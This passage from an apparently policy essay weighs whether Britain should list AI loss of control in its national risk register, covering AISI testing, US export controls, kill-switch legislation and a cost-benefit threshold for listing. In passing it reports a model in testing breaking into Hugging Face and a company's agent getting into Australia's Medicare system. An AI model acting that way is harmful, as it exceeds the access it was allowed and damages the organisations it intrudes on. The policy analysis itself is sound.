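Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Five days later the MI6 chief, Blaise Metreweli, backed a G20 agreement and said that "no nation can make this exponential tech safe alone", ABC News reported. The Compact has no agreed text yet, and it would not change much unless the United States, home to most of the leading developers, accepted it.

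On 2 December, Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). This is sensible advice, and it works whether or not the attacker used AI.

### The case for regulating AI where people use it

The government had reasons for not passing a general AI law. In the June debate the minister told the House of Lords that most AI systems are best regulated at the point of use, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A medical regulator, for example, understands the dangers of a diagnostic tool better than a new AI regulator would. Existing laws on data protection and online safety already apply, and in January ministers asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI.

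She also thought voluntary cooperation was working. AISI had tested more than 30 models, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. Another speaker argued that companies already have a commercial incentive to be safe, and that red tape would favour large firms with compliance departments over small ones. Lord Markham again objected that rivals and terrorist groups would ignore rules that bound Britain.

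The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is persuasive for a diagnostic tool or a recruitment system, but much weaker for loss of control. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so it had no users and no sector for a regulator to supervise. Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the minister what happens in an area with no competent regulator. She replied, correctly, that consistency is not always the most important principle, but she did not answer his question.

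Voluntary access also gives AISI no power to delay a release, a limit that peers raised on 16 June. One said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch, and that the company had released them anyway. He wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay releases. In the transcript published by the website Westminster Brief, the minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that officials had advised British companies on defending themselves, but she did not offer AISI that power. Earlier in June, Lord Tarassenko had pointed out that a future government could close AISI overnight, because no law establishes it.

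By autumn the government had accepted part of this criticism. In March Narayan had said it would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. Officials were beginning to plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could cover loss of control.

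Within about a week, the government had proposed a clause for the bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion. That is a fair concern about a power that Parliament had little time to consider. But a narrower power that applied only within Britain would achieve little, since American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. Even the broad version would be hard to enforce on a company with no British staff or customers.

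MPs still thought the framework was inadequate in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory access to models, incident reporting and a power to stop deployment. It praised AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree. The committee also thought people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, so it presented safety rules partly as a way to get the economic benefits. This answers the government's worry about growth better than another warning about catastrophe would have.

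### Action without a listing

Other governments have acted on AI without agreed science or a formal listing of the risk. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. American intelligence agencies had long listed China's technological ambitions as a threat, and officials did not need an estimate of how dangerous AI was to justify the restrictions. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Even someone who thinks AI will never escape human control could support that aim.

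The United States used export controls again in June 2026, this time on Anthropic's models. A peer told the Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to block anyone who was not an American citizen from using Mythos and Fable. The minister said the models had then become unavailable everywhere, including in the United States. Another peer defended the order, saying the Americans had found security flaws and used "the legislation that was available to them", according to the Westminster Brief transcript.

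American officials could act within hours because they already had the legal power. Britain had tested the same models in advance and knew about weaknesses in them, but had no power to stop them. In an emergency, a power to act is more useful than an entry in a register. But 90 minutes is very little time to work out who depends on a model. Allies also lost access, and the British minister could only say that she was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

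Congress has reacted to incidents as well. Ahmed reported on 30 July that members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill is still a proposal, and it followed some official warning, since the Director of National Intelligence's statement to the Senate earlier in the year had mentioned machines that might act autonomously. The timing suggests the breach helped prompt the bill, but the idea may well be older.

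Washington also has an official in charge, though an unusual choice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* names the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as chair of a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. His office also writes the annual threat assessment. This should lead to faster decisions after a warning, but it makes one person responsible for both judging the threat and the policy that depends on that judgement.

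The public warnings from Australia's security service had been about people misusing AI, but by November 2026, after the Medicare breach, the government was planning a crackdown on AI, Information Age reported. Ministers objected to a company's agent getting into a public health system, and to the long delay in telling them, without waiting for scientists to agree about superintelligence.

These cases share a weakness as models for Britain. Governments acted against a rival, a known flaw or an embarrassing breach, all of which were visible. A danger that gives no such warning would not have prompted the same response, yet a planning process is supposed to prepare for dangers of that kind.

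### Attention and ownership

Listing a risk in a national assessment could have four effects: drawing attention to the risk, giving it an owner, bringing money and exercises, and creating legal duties. The extent to which each has happened for AI varies a good deal.

Speeches and incidents have drawn much more attention than the register. Officials took almost two years to publish an analysis after the 2023 edition listed AI. By contrast, the Lords debate came less than three months after MI5's October 2025 warning, which Lord Fairfax quoted in the question that led to the debate. Burnham said he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, when the new register had no AI entry among its main risks.

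The most direct effect of listing an acute risk is that a lead department becomes responsible for it. The government has now assigned responsibility for AI by another route. The taskforce reports to the prime minister, who will also chair the cabinet committee. This resembles the central leadership that the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted for pandemics and other emergencies that affect the whole country, but it depends heavily on one prime minister's interest. A lead department remains responsible for flooding when the prime minister changes, but no such arrangement for loss of control has been made public.

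### Money and exercises

The 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The previous spending review had provided £200 million. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of the new money is for work on loss of control, and most of the listed purposes concern cyberattack. Cyberattack is also where the government can already show results. Narayan told Parliament that officials in two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments.

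Cyberattacks have scored entries in the register and have caused highly visible damage, so nobody can tell whether the entries or the damage attracted the funding. Unscored risks can attract funding too. According to the Cabinet Office, the government commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning after it published an assessment of how the loss of nature threatens national security. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Alignment Project, through which AISI and its partners are distributing up to £27 million for research.

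The lack of a public entry for loss of control matters most for exercises. Officials assess 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026 they had a separate team challenge the results for the first time. A listed risk that becomes much more serious also becomes a priority for the national exercise programme, which is due to hold a large exercise every year until 2030. A risk without a scenario has no routine way into either process.

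The response plan for AI agents could fill this gap if officials rehearse it. The Cabinet Office expects an incident involving agents to spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. In an exercise, officials might find out within a day that nobody knows who can order a cloud provider to shut down an agent, which would be much worse to discover during an incident.

### Legal duties

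Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, councils, emergency services and health bodies must assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them, and the national assessment helps them do so. Listing a risk there places no duty on AI developers, so an entry for loss of control could affect these public bodies well before it affected a developer.

Imposing duties on companies requires separate legislation, which can take a long time even for a well-established risk. Cyberattacks have been in the register for more than a decade, but the bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours was still before Parliament in November 2026. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers without waiting for a national risk score.

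### What an entry is worth

The earlier rule for listing a risk compared the downside of a needless entry with the loss that an entry would prevent. The record allows a more careful estimate of the loss prevented, which also depends on whether the government would have prepared without the entry.

Suppose good preparation would avoid a loss 1,000 times as large as the cost of a needless entry. If listing the risk raised the chance of good preparation by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit if the risk materialized would be 500 times that cost, and officials should list the risk when its probability is above about 0.2%. If listing raised the chance by only 2.5 points, the benefit would be 25 times the cost and the threshold would rise to about 4%.

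The hypothetical adviser who puts the danger at 2% would recommend an entry in the first case and oppose it in the second, without changing their mind about the science. The adviser at 20% would recommend an entry in both cases, and the one at 0.1% in neither.

Officials completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, or 36%, which gives a rough idea of how much follow-through to expect. If an entry for loss of control achieved 36% of the possible benefit, the threshold would be about 0.3%, and the adviser at 2% would still want the entry. The 36% figure is generous because officials often finish the easiest recommendations first. Using it also means assuming that they choose a scenario close enough to the real event, which they failed to do for Covid-19.
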